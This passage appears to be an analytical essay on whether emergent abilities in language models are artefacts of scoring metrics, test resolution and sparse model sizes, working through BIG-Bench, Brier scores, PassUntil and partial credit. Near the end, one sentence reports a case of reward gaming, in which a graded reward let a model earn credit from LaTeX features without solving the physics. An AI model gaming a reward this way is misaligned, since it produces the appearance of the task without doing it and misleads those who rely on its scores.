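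The researchers could pick a value of c that gave a striking curve, but nobody picks the cut-off on a multiple-choice question, which depends on how much probability the model gives the strongest wrong option. The experiment therefore shows what a cut-off can do, but not how often questions on multiple-choice tests are bunched near their cut-offs.

### The metrics behind the reported jumps

If scoring rules cause the jumps, the jumps should appear mostly under certain rules. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the published BIG-Bench results, because outsiders could not run most of the model families involved. They used a formula from the BIG-Bench paper called the emergence score. For a score that rises with scale, it is

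(highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step between neighbouring models)

A high value means the total gain is large compared with the typical step. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks, at most 5 showed possible emergence, including exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlapping word sequences. ROUGE-L-Sum gives partial credit, but in the researchers' simulations its score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

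Schaeffer and colleagues treated the emergence score as only suggestive, so they also used hand-labelled cases from Wei's list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. BIG-Bench supplied 67 of the 137, according to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*. In the labelled BIG-Bench cases, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics. Multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of those cases, or at least 62 if the total was 67.

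The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, which Schaeffer and colleagues don't report. A hypothetical suite of 200 tasks might have 67 jumps, 62 of them under the two metrics. If 100 tasks use the two metrics, 62% of those tasks show a jump, compared with 5% of the others, which is strong evidence that the metric matters. If 180 tasks use them, the rates are 34% and 25%, and with only 20 tasks in the comparison group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

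The count of 39 metrics has the same weakness. Some of them, such as "gender_bias_score" and "targets_reached", seem designed for a particular task. A metric that applies to only one or two tasks has few chances to show a jump, so the absence of one is almost no evidence that its scoring is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and they take the lack of jumps under other metrics as a sign that the same answers would look gradual under those metrics. The totals can't establish this, though a task-by-task comparison could.

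They also suggest that chance could explain some jumps, because a few are likely among a benchmark's many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000, even if every task uses every metric.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticises the emergence score using the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump. But the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and dividing the total gain of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5. The survey says that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, although their preprint states no cut-off. It proposes that scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but its own example would still fall below that range.

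On a test marked out of 100, an emergence score above 100 is possible only if the median step is less than one point, so the score depends heavily on how flat the curve is before it rises. The formula can also exaggerate tiny gains. A model family that scored 0%, 0%, 0% and 1% would have a median step of zero and therefore an infinite emergence score. A count based on this formula is a rough guide at best, whichever cut-off the researchers used.

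Schaeffer and colleagues' test on LaMDA avoids most of these problems because it compares two scores for the same answers. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored its outputs, which were available through BIG-Bench, with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared, which is good evidence that LaMDA's probabilities changed gradually on those tasks even though its accuracy jumped.

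The sample is also very small. According to the survey, it includes three tasks, and one of them, about Swahili and English proverbs, showed no emergence under the original metric either. That leaves two tasks and one model family. Other researchers have since reported jumps that persist under the Brier score.

### Which score should count

Some critics accept that the jumps can disappear under another score but don't think this makes them unreal. In a forum discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter argued that accuracy is a natural measure that people chose before they knew how the results would look, while the gradual measures came later and differed from case to case. Anyone can find a transformation that straightens a rising curve after seeing it, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted the curve.

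Another participant replied that partial credit is not contrived. Researchers may not have thought of it simply because teachers don't usually grade that way, for reasons that have more to do with the effort of grading than with how best to measure performance. The Brier score supports this reply, since Glenn Brier published it in 1950 to judge weather forecasts, not to explain away emergence. The same participant suggested testing whether progress continues to look gradual when researchers apply the same gradual scores to new benchmarks, as it should. This would answer the complaint about hindsight, because researchers would choose the score before seeing the results.

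Wei defends accuracy as a metric in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. He adds that benchmarks steer research, so they should measure the behaviour people want.

Wei's argument is stronger for arithmetic than for multiple choice. The Brier score uses the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so nobody has to decide how good a wrong answer is. Those probabilities can also matter in practice. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.52 gets the same full marks as one that gives it 0.99, but a small change in the question's wording could easily make the first model choose a wrong answer. Wei is right, though, that a person who acts on the model's choice gains nothing when the probability of the right option rises from 0.05 to 0.48.

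### How wrong options weaken the link with scale

The 2023 paper said that continuous scores such as the Brier score reveal "smooth, continuous, predictable" improvement. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), its three authors and several others examined where the regular relationship between compute and loss breaks down on the way to a multiple-choice result. They found that the Brier score does little to make performance more predictable.

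The researchers tested five families of openly available models. Pythia has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT has seven from 111 million to 13 billion. The other three, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, have only a few sizes, so the researchers relied on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They estimated the training compute of each model or checkpoint as six times its parameter count times the number of tokens it had been trained on.

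The twelve benchmarks included ARC, a set of science questions with an easy and a challenging part, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. For every question, the researchers used rank correlation to measure how closely a model family's scores tracked compute. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a higher score, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

They repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark. For ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the results were roughly as follows:

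| Stage of the calculation | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | 90% |
| Probability of the right option | 90% |
| Right option's share of the probability on all listed options | 40% |
| Brier score | Little or no further change |
| Accuracy | Lower again |

Turning log-probabilities into probabilities doesn't change the correlation here, because it leaves the models in the same order. The correlation drops sharply at the next stage, which divides the probability of the right option by the total probability of all the listed options. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. For each of three standard correlation measures, the correlations fell in the expected order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

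The division matters because a model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, so the listed options may receive very little of it. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.0010 and the only wrong option 0.0008, while a larger model gives them 0.0020 and 0.0024. The larger model gives the right option twice the probability, so its loss on that option is lower. But the right option's share of the two options' combined probability falls from 56% to 45%, so accuracy on the question drops from 1 to 0.

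Changes like this are plausible because Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute increases. This is probably because a model first learns what sort of answer fits. If a question asks for a chemical element, a better model will give more probability to element names in general, including the wrong ones among the options. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability on wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude.

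The Brier score removes the cut-off, so a small change in a share no longer causes a leap. But the wrong options still affect the score, because it is calculated from the shares left after the division. In the example with two options, it worsens from 0.40 to 0.60 even though the right option became twice as likely. No calculation from the shares alone can recover how probable the right option was before the division.

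With more than two options, how the model divides probability among the wrong ones also matters. The researchers give the example of a four-option question on which the right option has a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.72. With four options, a probability above 0.5 on the right one guarantees a correct answer and a probability below 0.25 guarantees a wrong one, but between those values the result depends on how the model divides the rest.

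Many questions could also flip from wrong to right together if the larger models in a family stop favouring one tempting kind of wrong answer, such as the option that repeats the most words from the question. Accuracy on the test could then jump even though the probability of the right answers rises no faster than before. The 2024 study did not look for such jumps, but its measurements show that the probabilities of wrong options vary enough to make them possible.

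Some of the final drop, from the Brier score to accuracy, would happen even if performance never fell as compute rose. Accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so it cannot closely track a steady rise in compute. If a question flips from wrong to right once and never flips back, its rank correlation with compute is about √(3q(1 − q)), where q is the share of models that answer correctly. The maximum is 0.87, reached when the flip comes halfway through the family. The correlation exceeds 0.75 only if between a quarter and three quarters of the models get the question right. If only the tenth of models with the most compute do, it is 0.52. This limit does not affect the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because the right option's share can take any value between 0 and 1.

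Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that the fluctuations on individual questions don't cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the mark on a question without an opposite change elsewhere. A forecaster can therefore learn little about accuracy from the average probability on wrong options. This is a sound objection to calculating a test's accuracy from average probabilities, but a weaker explanation of erratic benchmark totals, since the correlations concern single questions. A test with a thousand questions could improve quite steadily even if the answers to many of them flipped between right and wrong.

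The researchers suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, to find where the right option will become more probable than any wrong one. They leave open whether such predictions would be accurate enough to be useful.

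## When a score of zero only means the test was too small

A language model that scores 0 out of 100 may still occasionally succeed at the task. If each of n questions is marked right or wrong, the lowest score above zero is 1/n, so a test of 100 questions cannot give a result between 0% and 1%. This 1/n limit is the test's resolution, meaning the smallest success rate, or difference in success rate, that it can register.

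Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.1%. The chance that it gets all 100 questions wrong is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. If it does get one right, it scores 1%, which is ten times too high. The next table gives the chance of scoring exactly zero for four models, each ten times as likely to succeed as the one above it:

| True success rate | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
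|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

On 100 questions, these models would typically score something like 0%, 0%, 1% and 10%. The first tenfold improvement doesn't show up, and the last one looks like a new ability.

A score of zero on n questions puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the true success rate, at 95% confidence. The limit is the rate P at which a model would still fail all n questions 5% of the time, so (1 − P)^n = 0.05. This gives P ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero out of 100 is therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 3%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a model would have to fail all of about 3,000 questions.

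Scores that count tokens have finer resolution because n answers of L tokens each provide nL observations, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. By the p^L formula, a model that gets 25% of digits right on sums with five-digit answers gets a whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. On 100 sums, it will write around 125 correct digits out of 500 but will most likely score zero under exact match.

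Guessing makes small gains even harder to see. On 100 four-option questions, a model that always guesses will average 25%, but its score will usually fall between about 17% and 33%. A model that knows 1% of the answers and guesses the rest has a true score of 25.75%. The test would need about 13,000 questions for that 0.75-point gain to equal two standard errors. If the questions required written answers and guessing never worked, the same model would have a 95% chance of getting at least one right out of 300.

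### More sums for GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues named poor resolution as a secondary cause of apparent emergence, after the choice of metric. To test this, they still scored the GPT-3 models by exact match but gave them more multiplication and addition problems of the same kind. All four models then scored above chance on both tasks, which undercuts the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability altogether. The later rise in scores is no more gradual, however, because measuring low scores more precisely doesn't change the high ones.

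When scores are this low, a program can also score above chance without being able to add. If it answered 1,099 to every sum of two three-digit numbers, it would be right once in 900 tries, or 0.11% of the time, because that is the most common total. For four-digit numbers, always answering 10,999 would be right once in 9,000 tries. A tiny score is better evidence of skill if it is higher than a fixed answer would get, or if it keeps rising with model size.

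Most benchmarks are harder to enlarge than arithmetic tests, for which a program can write and mark as many new sums as anyone wants. HumanEval, OpenAI's programming benchmark, has only 164 problems, and a model solves one by writing code that passes all of its tests. If a model gets one attempt at each problem, its lowest possible score above zero is about 0.6%.

### Asking the same question thousands of times

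Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, increased resolution without adding questions. When a model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeated attempts at a question give different answers, so each question has its own pass rate. Their method, PassUntil, estimates it in four steps:

1. Sample an answer and check it immediately.
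2. Keep going until r answers have passed, with r set to 1 or 2.
3. If this took K samples, record r/K as the pass rate.
4. Give up at a maximum K of 100,000, or 10,000 on HumanEval.

If r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on the 400th attempt, the estimate is 0.5%. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all questions. Easy questions finish after a few attempts, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones. The "infinite resolution" of the title assumes unlimited computing, and the cap means that some questions still end with no correct answers.

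Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the reference answer would take much less compute, but it would miss other ways of giving a correct answer. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and GPT-4's tokenizer can represent even the string "123" as one, two or three tokens.

Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable. With r this small, though, the estimate is too high on average. Suppose the true rate is 1% and r is 1. The first attempt passes 1% of the time, and the estimate is then 100%, which alone adds one percentage point to the average. Including the cases where the first pass comes later, the average estimate is about 4.7%. Setting r to 2 lowers it to about 1.9%. The paper doesn't discuss this bias, though it may not affect every result. The pass rates listed for two HumanEval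 problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, so the researchers apparently counted passes in a fixed number of samples for those problems.

They did deal with questions that a model can get right by chance. One of their tasks, Emoji Movie, asks which film a row of emojis describes and accepts any answer that contains the title. Titles that are common words, such as "It", turned up about as often in the output of small models as of large ones. The researchers removed nine such questions out of 50. From Date Understanding, a set of questions about calendar dates, they removed three that a model could answer by copying from the question. They also say that PassUntil is suitable only where guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple choice.

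Rare successes can matter in practice if a computer can check the answers. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies success over many attempts for this reason, and tries to predict it from a limited budget because sampling on that scale can be too expensive.

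### A straight line through the low scores

The exact-match formula derived earlier from p^L can be rewritten for a pass rate P:

P = exp(−A · N^(−b))

Here N is the number of parameters, b is again the rate at which loss falls, and A absorbs the length of the answer. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log P) = log A − b · log N

so the left-hand side plotted against log N is a straight line. Hu and colleagues call this the task scaling law. In principle, anyone can measure the pass rates of a few small models, draw the line and read off the pass rate of a larger one. A measured score of zero is useless for this, because its logarithm is infinite, whereas a score of 0.001% gives a point on the chart.

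To test the law, the researchers trained two series of seven models each, ranging from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters. They trained one series on code and the other on code and other text. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models, which had up to 1.54 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rate of the seventh in two ways. The first method averaged the pass rates over the whole test before fitting a line. The second fitted a curve to each question separately and then averaged the predictions, because easy questions can reach 100% while hard ones have barely started to improve.

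| Task and series | Actual pass rate | Predicted question by question | Predicted from the test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% (0.05% off) | 6.55% (9% off) |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% (3% off) | 5.19% (21% off) |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.352% (1.7% off) | 0.377% (9% off) |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.311% (19% off) | 0.238% (9% off) |

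The errors are percentages of the actual pass rate. Predicting question by question worked better on three of the four tests, but some hard questions had too few passes to fit a curve. For those, the researchers predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, P, using the relationship they had measured on easier questions. On HumanEval, −log P was about 0.22 times the total loss. The two would be equal if the reference solution were the only way to pass, so the models evidently passed mostly with other programs. On Date Understanding, where correct answers can vary little, the factor was 0.96.

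The paper's abstract features the 0.05% error, which must be partly luck. Even with 10,000 samples for each of the 164 problems, random variation would probably leave the measured pass rate uncertain by more than that. The other three errors, from 1.7% to 19%, are a better guide to the method's accuracy.

The extrapolation is also very short. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute. On the fitted curve for the first series, HumanEval scores rise only from about 4% to 6.5% between those two models. None of the predicted scores is above 7%, so the experiment shows that a low score can be predicted from slightly lower ones. It doesn't test whether the line would correctly predict where the steep climb from 10% to 90% occurs, which is what people call emergence.

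In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of curve at higher scores, with training compute in place of N. They used models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained at Apple. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit, predictions were off by an average of two percentage points over twelve benchmarks. On HumanEval the error was about 5% of the actual score. For multiple choice, they rescaled the results so that guessing scored zero. But they fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The results are good evidence for the shape of the curve once ordinary tests register some success, but measuring the near-zero stretch still takes methods like PassUntil.

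### Tasks that improved faster than the law

Some tasks did not follow the law even with better resolution. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning, in which a model has to pick up an odd pattern from four examples. In one, the model must rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and in another it only has to copy a list of letters. On five of the eight, the line curved downward, which means that b grew as the models got larger. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. This definition is stricter than a steep rise on an ordinary chart, because a task that follows the law can also look flat and then climb there.

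On the other three tasks, one or both of the two smallest models never passed in up to 100,000 samples per question, which left gaps in the data. Each task had only 20 questions. The count of five may also be too high, because it appears to include a two-digit arithmetic task that the appendix describes as showing an "inverse scaling trend", where larger models do worse.

Averaging could also have caused some of the curvature. The researchers fitted these tasks only from the test average because they thought the questions probably didn't differ much in difficulty. If difficulty did vary, the average could speed up even though no question did. Suppose a model passes one question 37% of the time and another 0.005% of the time, and both follow the law with b = 0.3. Each tenfold increase in size then halves −log P for each question. For the average of the two pass rates, −log P falls by about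 30% over the first tenfold increase and by 47% over the fifth. The average can never improve faster than the fastest-improving question, so a mix of difficulties can explain the bend but not a very steep stretch after it.

A popular explanation for emergence is that tasks need several steps to go right. Hu and colleagues prove that this would have the opposite effect on their chart. If every step obeys the law and a model's chance of success is the product of the chances for the steps, then

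−log P = A₁ · N^(−b₁) + A₂ · N^(−b₂) + …

As models grow, the terms with a large b shrink fastest, so the slowest-improving step increasingly determines the result. Each tenfold increase in size therefore reduces −log P by a smaller percentage than the last, or by the same percentage if every step has the same b. For example, let −log P be 5 for a step with b = 0.6 and 1 for a step with b = 0.2. The total falls by 69% with the first tenfold increase, 62% with the second and 54% with the third. This agrees with the earlier result that longer answers delay the rise without steepening it. The proof assumes that the steps' chances of success multiply, which fails when errors in different steps are related.

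As an alternative, they suggest that a model may contain several circuits, parts of the network that each perform the same task by a different method. If each circuit follows the law and the best one determines the answer, the task's curve matches that of the best circuit at each model size. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster with size will eventually overtake the one that was best, and the curve bends downward at that point. They took the idea from research on grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a general rule.

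A curve based on two circuits fitted the five tasks better than a straight line did, but this was to be expected, because the curve has four adjustable numbers where the line has two, and there were at most seven models per task. The paper calls this test "superficial", and nobody looked inside the models for the circuits. If the idea is right, forecasts based on small models are less reliable, because those models could follow the law closely while a second method, still too weak to affect their scores, was improving faster.

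### Too few model sizes

Even a perfectly measured curve can look like a jump if it has only a few points. Suppose a score follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising from 10% to 90% as model size increases tenfold. Google's PaLM models are spaced about eightfold apart in size, and three models with that spacing could score 0.3%, 12% and 88%. Adding two models at two and four times the size of the middle one would show the score rising from 12% to 34%, 66% and then 88%.

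*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that published cases of emergence may include only five models across many orders of magnitude of scale. With many more models on the chart, several of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent showed smooth S-curves. Each point on such a chart also usually represents a single training run, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when runs are repeated, some can succeed while others fail.

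Wei accepts that the curve would probably be smooth if developers trained models of enough sizes. But he replies that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extending the flat part would not reveal where the rise begins. He says OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while nobody could predict certain behaviours even from models with half the compute.

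Wei is right that testing extra model sizes addresses the sharpness of a jump but not its unpredictability. But his argument depends on scores being truly flat among the smaller models, and a low-resolution test can make a slope look flat. Where PassUntil detects pass rates rising from one in 100,000, researchers can extend the trend to larger models. This helps on tasks that follow the scaling law, but much less on tasks where improvement accelerates, and the method doesn't apply to multiple choice. Wei also mentions a limit to the idea of a flat stretch. A network with one or two parameters can't do anything, so almost any task has a flat stretch if the chart starts with small enough models.

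### How many jumps chance could produce

Searching a large benchmark for jumps will turn up some that are only noise, as Schaeffer and colleagues warned. The published version of their paper still puts the number of combinations of task, metric and model family at a million, but its figures multiply to 88,000. Even that is probably far too high, because it assumes about 40 metrics for each of the 220 tasks, while the paper counts only 39 preferred metrics in all of BIG-Bench. With one metric per task and ten model families, there would be 2,200 combinations. Extra metrics also don't add many independent chances of a false jump, since they score the same answers.

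Chance could still produce quite a few small jumps. If all 2,200 combinations were four-option tests with 100 questions, and every model were guessing, the largest model in a family would score 35% or more about 1.6% of the time. That would produce about 36 apparent gains of at least ten points. Researchers would have to ignore scores under about 45% to keep the risk of even one false alarm in the whole search below 5%.

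Luck is much less likely to explain large jumps. A guessing model has less than one chance in ten million of scoring 50% on such a test, so even 88,000 attempts would be very unlikely to produce that score even once. Luck doesn't explain GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition either, particularly since LaMDA's arithmetic scores also rose sharply. Multiple comparisons are a good reason to doubt a modest gain on a short test in a single model family, especially if someone noticed it only after looking through hundreds of charts.

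## What partial credit reveals and what it hides

A larger all-or-nothing test can detect rare successes, but it gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Partial credit does reward such answers, so someone has to decide which wrong answers are better than others. The common partial-credit scores reward quite different things, and each can give marks for answers that show no skill.

### What the common scores pay for

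Counting correct digits works well if a model learns addition column by column. Suppose it has learned to add the last column but still writes random digits in the three before it. On average it will get 32.5% of these four digits right, up from 10% when all four were random, but its chance of getting all four right is still only 0.1%. The 10% comes from guessing, since a random digit is right a tenth of the time. The formula (score − c) / (1 − c), where c is the score from random digits, removes the credit for guessing and turns 32.5% into 25%, or one column out of four.

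Digit counts also ignore place value. If the right answer is 8,407, then 3,407 has three correct digits but is 5,000 too low, while 8,399 has only one correct digit and is off by 8.

Token edit distance handles missing and surplus digits better than comparing digits position by position. If a model writes 407 instead of 8,407, comparing the digits from the left finds no matches. With one token per digit, the edit distance is 1, which correctly suggests that most of the addition worked. But a blank answer is four edits away from 8,407, while a random four-digit number averages 3.6 edits or slightly fewer. A model that starts guessing where it used to leave a blank will therefore seem to have improved.

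*PHYBench* (2025) uses edit distance to score physics formulas. Its scoring program turns each formula into a tree of symbols, counts the edits needed to reach the correct tree, and divides that count by the correct tree's size to get r. An exact answer scores 100, and a wrong one scores 60 − 100r, or 0 if r is above 0.6. Correcting the last small mistake in an answer with r = 0.1 therefore raises its score from 50 to 100. Even with this partial credit, the score jumps by at least 40 points when an answer becomes exactly right.

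BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers developed for translations and summaries, count the words or word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. They can register progress when a translation that used to be gibberish now has all but one word right. They are much less reliable as measures of meaning. ROUGE-L, for example, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "the court found the defendant guilty", the answer "the court found the defendant not guilty" contains all of its words in order and scores about 92%. "Judges convicted him" is a fair paraphrase, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

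The probability of the correct answer, as earlier examples showed, can rise well before a model gives that answer. But a model can also improve its probabilities just by becoming less confident. Imagine two models that know nothing about a set of two-option questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Average loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.99 to an option chosen at random | 50% | 2.31 | 0.98 |
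| Gives 0.5 to each option | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The second model has a much better loss and Brier score because it is never confidently wrong. Avoiding confident errors is useful in a forecaster, but it is not the same as knowing the subject.

Something like this may have happened in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as the models grew, then separated at about the scale where accuracy rose. They attribute the joint movement to larger models producing fewer extreme probabilities. If so, that change accounts for part of the fall in loss on those tasks, which makes the fall weaker evidence of hidden progress than the fall in loss on written answers.

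Scoring intermediate steps is the form of partial credit closest to how a teacher grades. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics problems, gives each solution a strict score for the final answer and a process score. Graders divide the model's solution into key steps and score each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution has a slip, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. The solution doesn't have to follow the reference derivation. A model that sets up the right equations and then drops a minus sign can earn most of the process marks.

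Such a rubric can reward padding if graders average the marks for each step. A solution with one correct step and one fatal mistake would get 50%. Adding eight correct but trivial steps would raise the score to 90% without bringing the solution any closer to the right answer.

### A sudden change in skill that looks gradual

Partial credit can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose that models up to a certain size add two random four-digit numbers column by column and ignore every carry, though they write the whole total in the leftmost column. They would answer 8,307 for 5,264 + 3,143. All larger models carry correctly, so the skill of carrying appears all at once.

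The smaller models' accuracy on the last four digits follows from how often each column receives a carry:

- **Units:** nothing carries into this column, so the digit is always right.
- **Tens:** of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to 10 or more. The tens digit is right the other 55% of the time.
- **Hundreds:** the tens column produces a carry if its digits add up to at least 10 (45%), or if they add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the units (10% × 45%). That makes 49.5%, so the hundreds digit is right 50.5% of the time.
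- **Thousands:** by the same reasoning, the chance of an incoming carry is 45% + 10% × 49.5%, or 49.95%. The digit is right about 50% of the time.

The average of 100%, 55%, 50.5% and 50.05% is about 64%. The whole answer is right only if none of the last three columns produces a carry. The chance of that is 0.55³, or about 17%.

Adding a still smaller model that writes random digits gives this picture:

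| What the model does | Last four digits right | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Writes random digits | 10% | 0.01% or less |
| Adds each column, ignores carries | 64% | 17% |
| Adds and carries | 100% | 100% |

Each row differs from the one before by an entire procedure that the model either has or lacks, so neither change is gradual. The digit score nevertheless rises by 54 points and then by 36, which looks like steady progress with slightly diminishing returns, while exact match rises by 17 points and then by 83. A smoother curve under partial credit therefore does not prove that the learning was gradual.

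Checking the scores against the p^L formula would not help either. With p at 0.639 and L at 4, the formula predicts an exact match of 16.7%, and the actual figure is 16.6%. This agreement is a coincidence, because the digits differ in accuracy, which lowers exact match, and errors in neighbouring columns tend to occur together, which raises it by almost the same amount. A researcher who saw both scores could easily conclude that the models' accuracy per digit was simply improving steadily.

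Scoring the questions in two groups would reveal the difference. On sums that need no carry into the last four digits, the column-adding models and the carrying models both score 100%. On all other sums, exact match rises from 0% for the column-adding models to 100% for the carrying models. If models learned to carry gradually, models of some sizes would get only some of these sums right, though a family with too few sizes might not show this.

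### The jumps that remained under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT

If the lack of partial credit caused the jumps, adding it should smooth them out. Wei and colleagues tried this on three BIG-Bench tasks, and the jumps remained under every metric BIG-Bench supplied for those tasks. The metrics included BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, the last of which uses a neural network trained to judge how close two texts are in meaning. The researchers left out two other emergent tasks, one on unscrambling words and one on repeating and copying text, because they thought only exact match made sense there.

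"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" points out that scoring only the final answer cannot explain why the quality of a model's intermediate steps also rises suddenly above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that ROUGE-L-Sum, one of the scores in this group, is itself sharp. When a question has several reference answers, the score combines the matches with all of them. Suppose a model writes A B C D E, and the two references are A B F G H and A C H I E. The longest match is A B with the first reference and A C E with the second. Four of the model's five words (A, B, C and E) therefore count, even though neither reference matches more than three. Combining matches helps models with few errors most, because one reference can cover a word that another misses.

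This is a fair point about tasks with several references, but with just one reference there is nothing to combine. The paper's appendix also has no similar analysis of BLEU or BLEURT. For BLEU, a rough calculation is possible. In its usual form, it takes the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match the reference. If each word is right with probability p and errors are independent, those shares are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is

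(p · p² · p³ · p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5

Ignoring chance matches and the penalty for answers that are too short, BLEU is about 18% at a word accuracy of 0.5, 57% at 0.8, and 88% at 0.95. These are the scores exact match would give on an answer two and a half words long, so BLEU hides a good deal of early progress even though it gives partial credit.

That weakens the BLEU evidence on the flat part of the curve. It does less to explain the steep part, because under the earlier power law, raising p to a higher power moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper. If BLEU scores on these tasks rose quickly, the models' word accuracy probably did too. But three tasks with such crude scores provide little more than a reason to doubt that exact match explains everything.

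### The dispute over which score is right

Wei objected to giving 37 any credit as an answer to 15 + 23 because the amount would be arbitrary. Common scoring methods support his objection, since they disagree on the amount. Counting correct digits gives 37 half marks. A score based on the size of the error would give it nearly full marks, since it is less than 3% too low. Token edit distance gives it no credit if the model treats 37 as a single token.

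Schaeffer thinks exact match is no less odd. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he calls such metrics "very harsh judges". In a 2024 interview about his work with Schaeffer and colleagues, Brando Miranda compared exact match with school exams, where teachers give some credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, rather than deciding that the pupil cannot do mathematics.

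Miranda suggests that people who care about accuracy can study progress properly by finding scores that stay close to what they want to know but change less abruptly. The score for studying a model's development need not be the one for deciding whether it is useful. The Stanford researchers also accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that people's own judgements might have thresholds.

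The school comparison supports using each kind of scoring for a different purpose. A teacher gives marks for method to find out what the pupil has learned, while someone who relies on the pupil's arithmetic to pay a bill needs the right total. Wei's argument is persuasive about cases like the bill, where only a correct answer is useful. It doesn't show that the model's skill changed abruptly, because people can need correct answers whether the skill behind them developed gradually or suddenly.

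Some participants in the forum discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues took a middle position. One thought the paper made a reasonable point about how easily researchers can manipulate metrics to fit a story, but that its title and abstract claimed too much, because accuracy is sometimes the right metric. Another said that requiring a long answer to be entirely correct doesn't invalidate a test, since many abilities people care about require that, but saw the smooth curves as evidence in favour of predictability. A third said that an AI that can design 90% of a pathogen might be harmless while one that can design all of it is deadly, and saw this all-or-nothing outcome as a reason to look for a gradual measure that could warn of it.

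The discussion also raised a useful objection to arguing from the shape of curves at all, because transforming a score can create a jump as well as remove one. One participant therefore proposed calling an ability's emergence a mirage if and only if extrapolating a smooth score predicts when the ability will appear. This is a better criterion than the shape of a curve because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

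Some tasks have no clear pass mark, so exact match is not always possible. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, abandoned pass-or-fail marking for 346 questions because judging whether an answer fits its historical setting involved too much grey area, even for human experts. It scores those answers by degree, through pairwise comparisons with other answers.

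Partial credit carries a further risk when developers train models on it, because the model learns to maximise the score. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a right-or-wrong reward for this reason. Its graded alternative also rewarded features of LaTeX, the typesetting language for formulas, that a model can produce without solving the physics.

### Vietnam's official marking scheme

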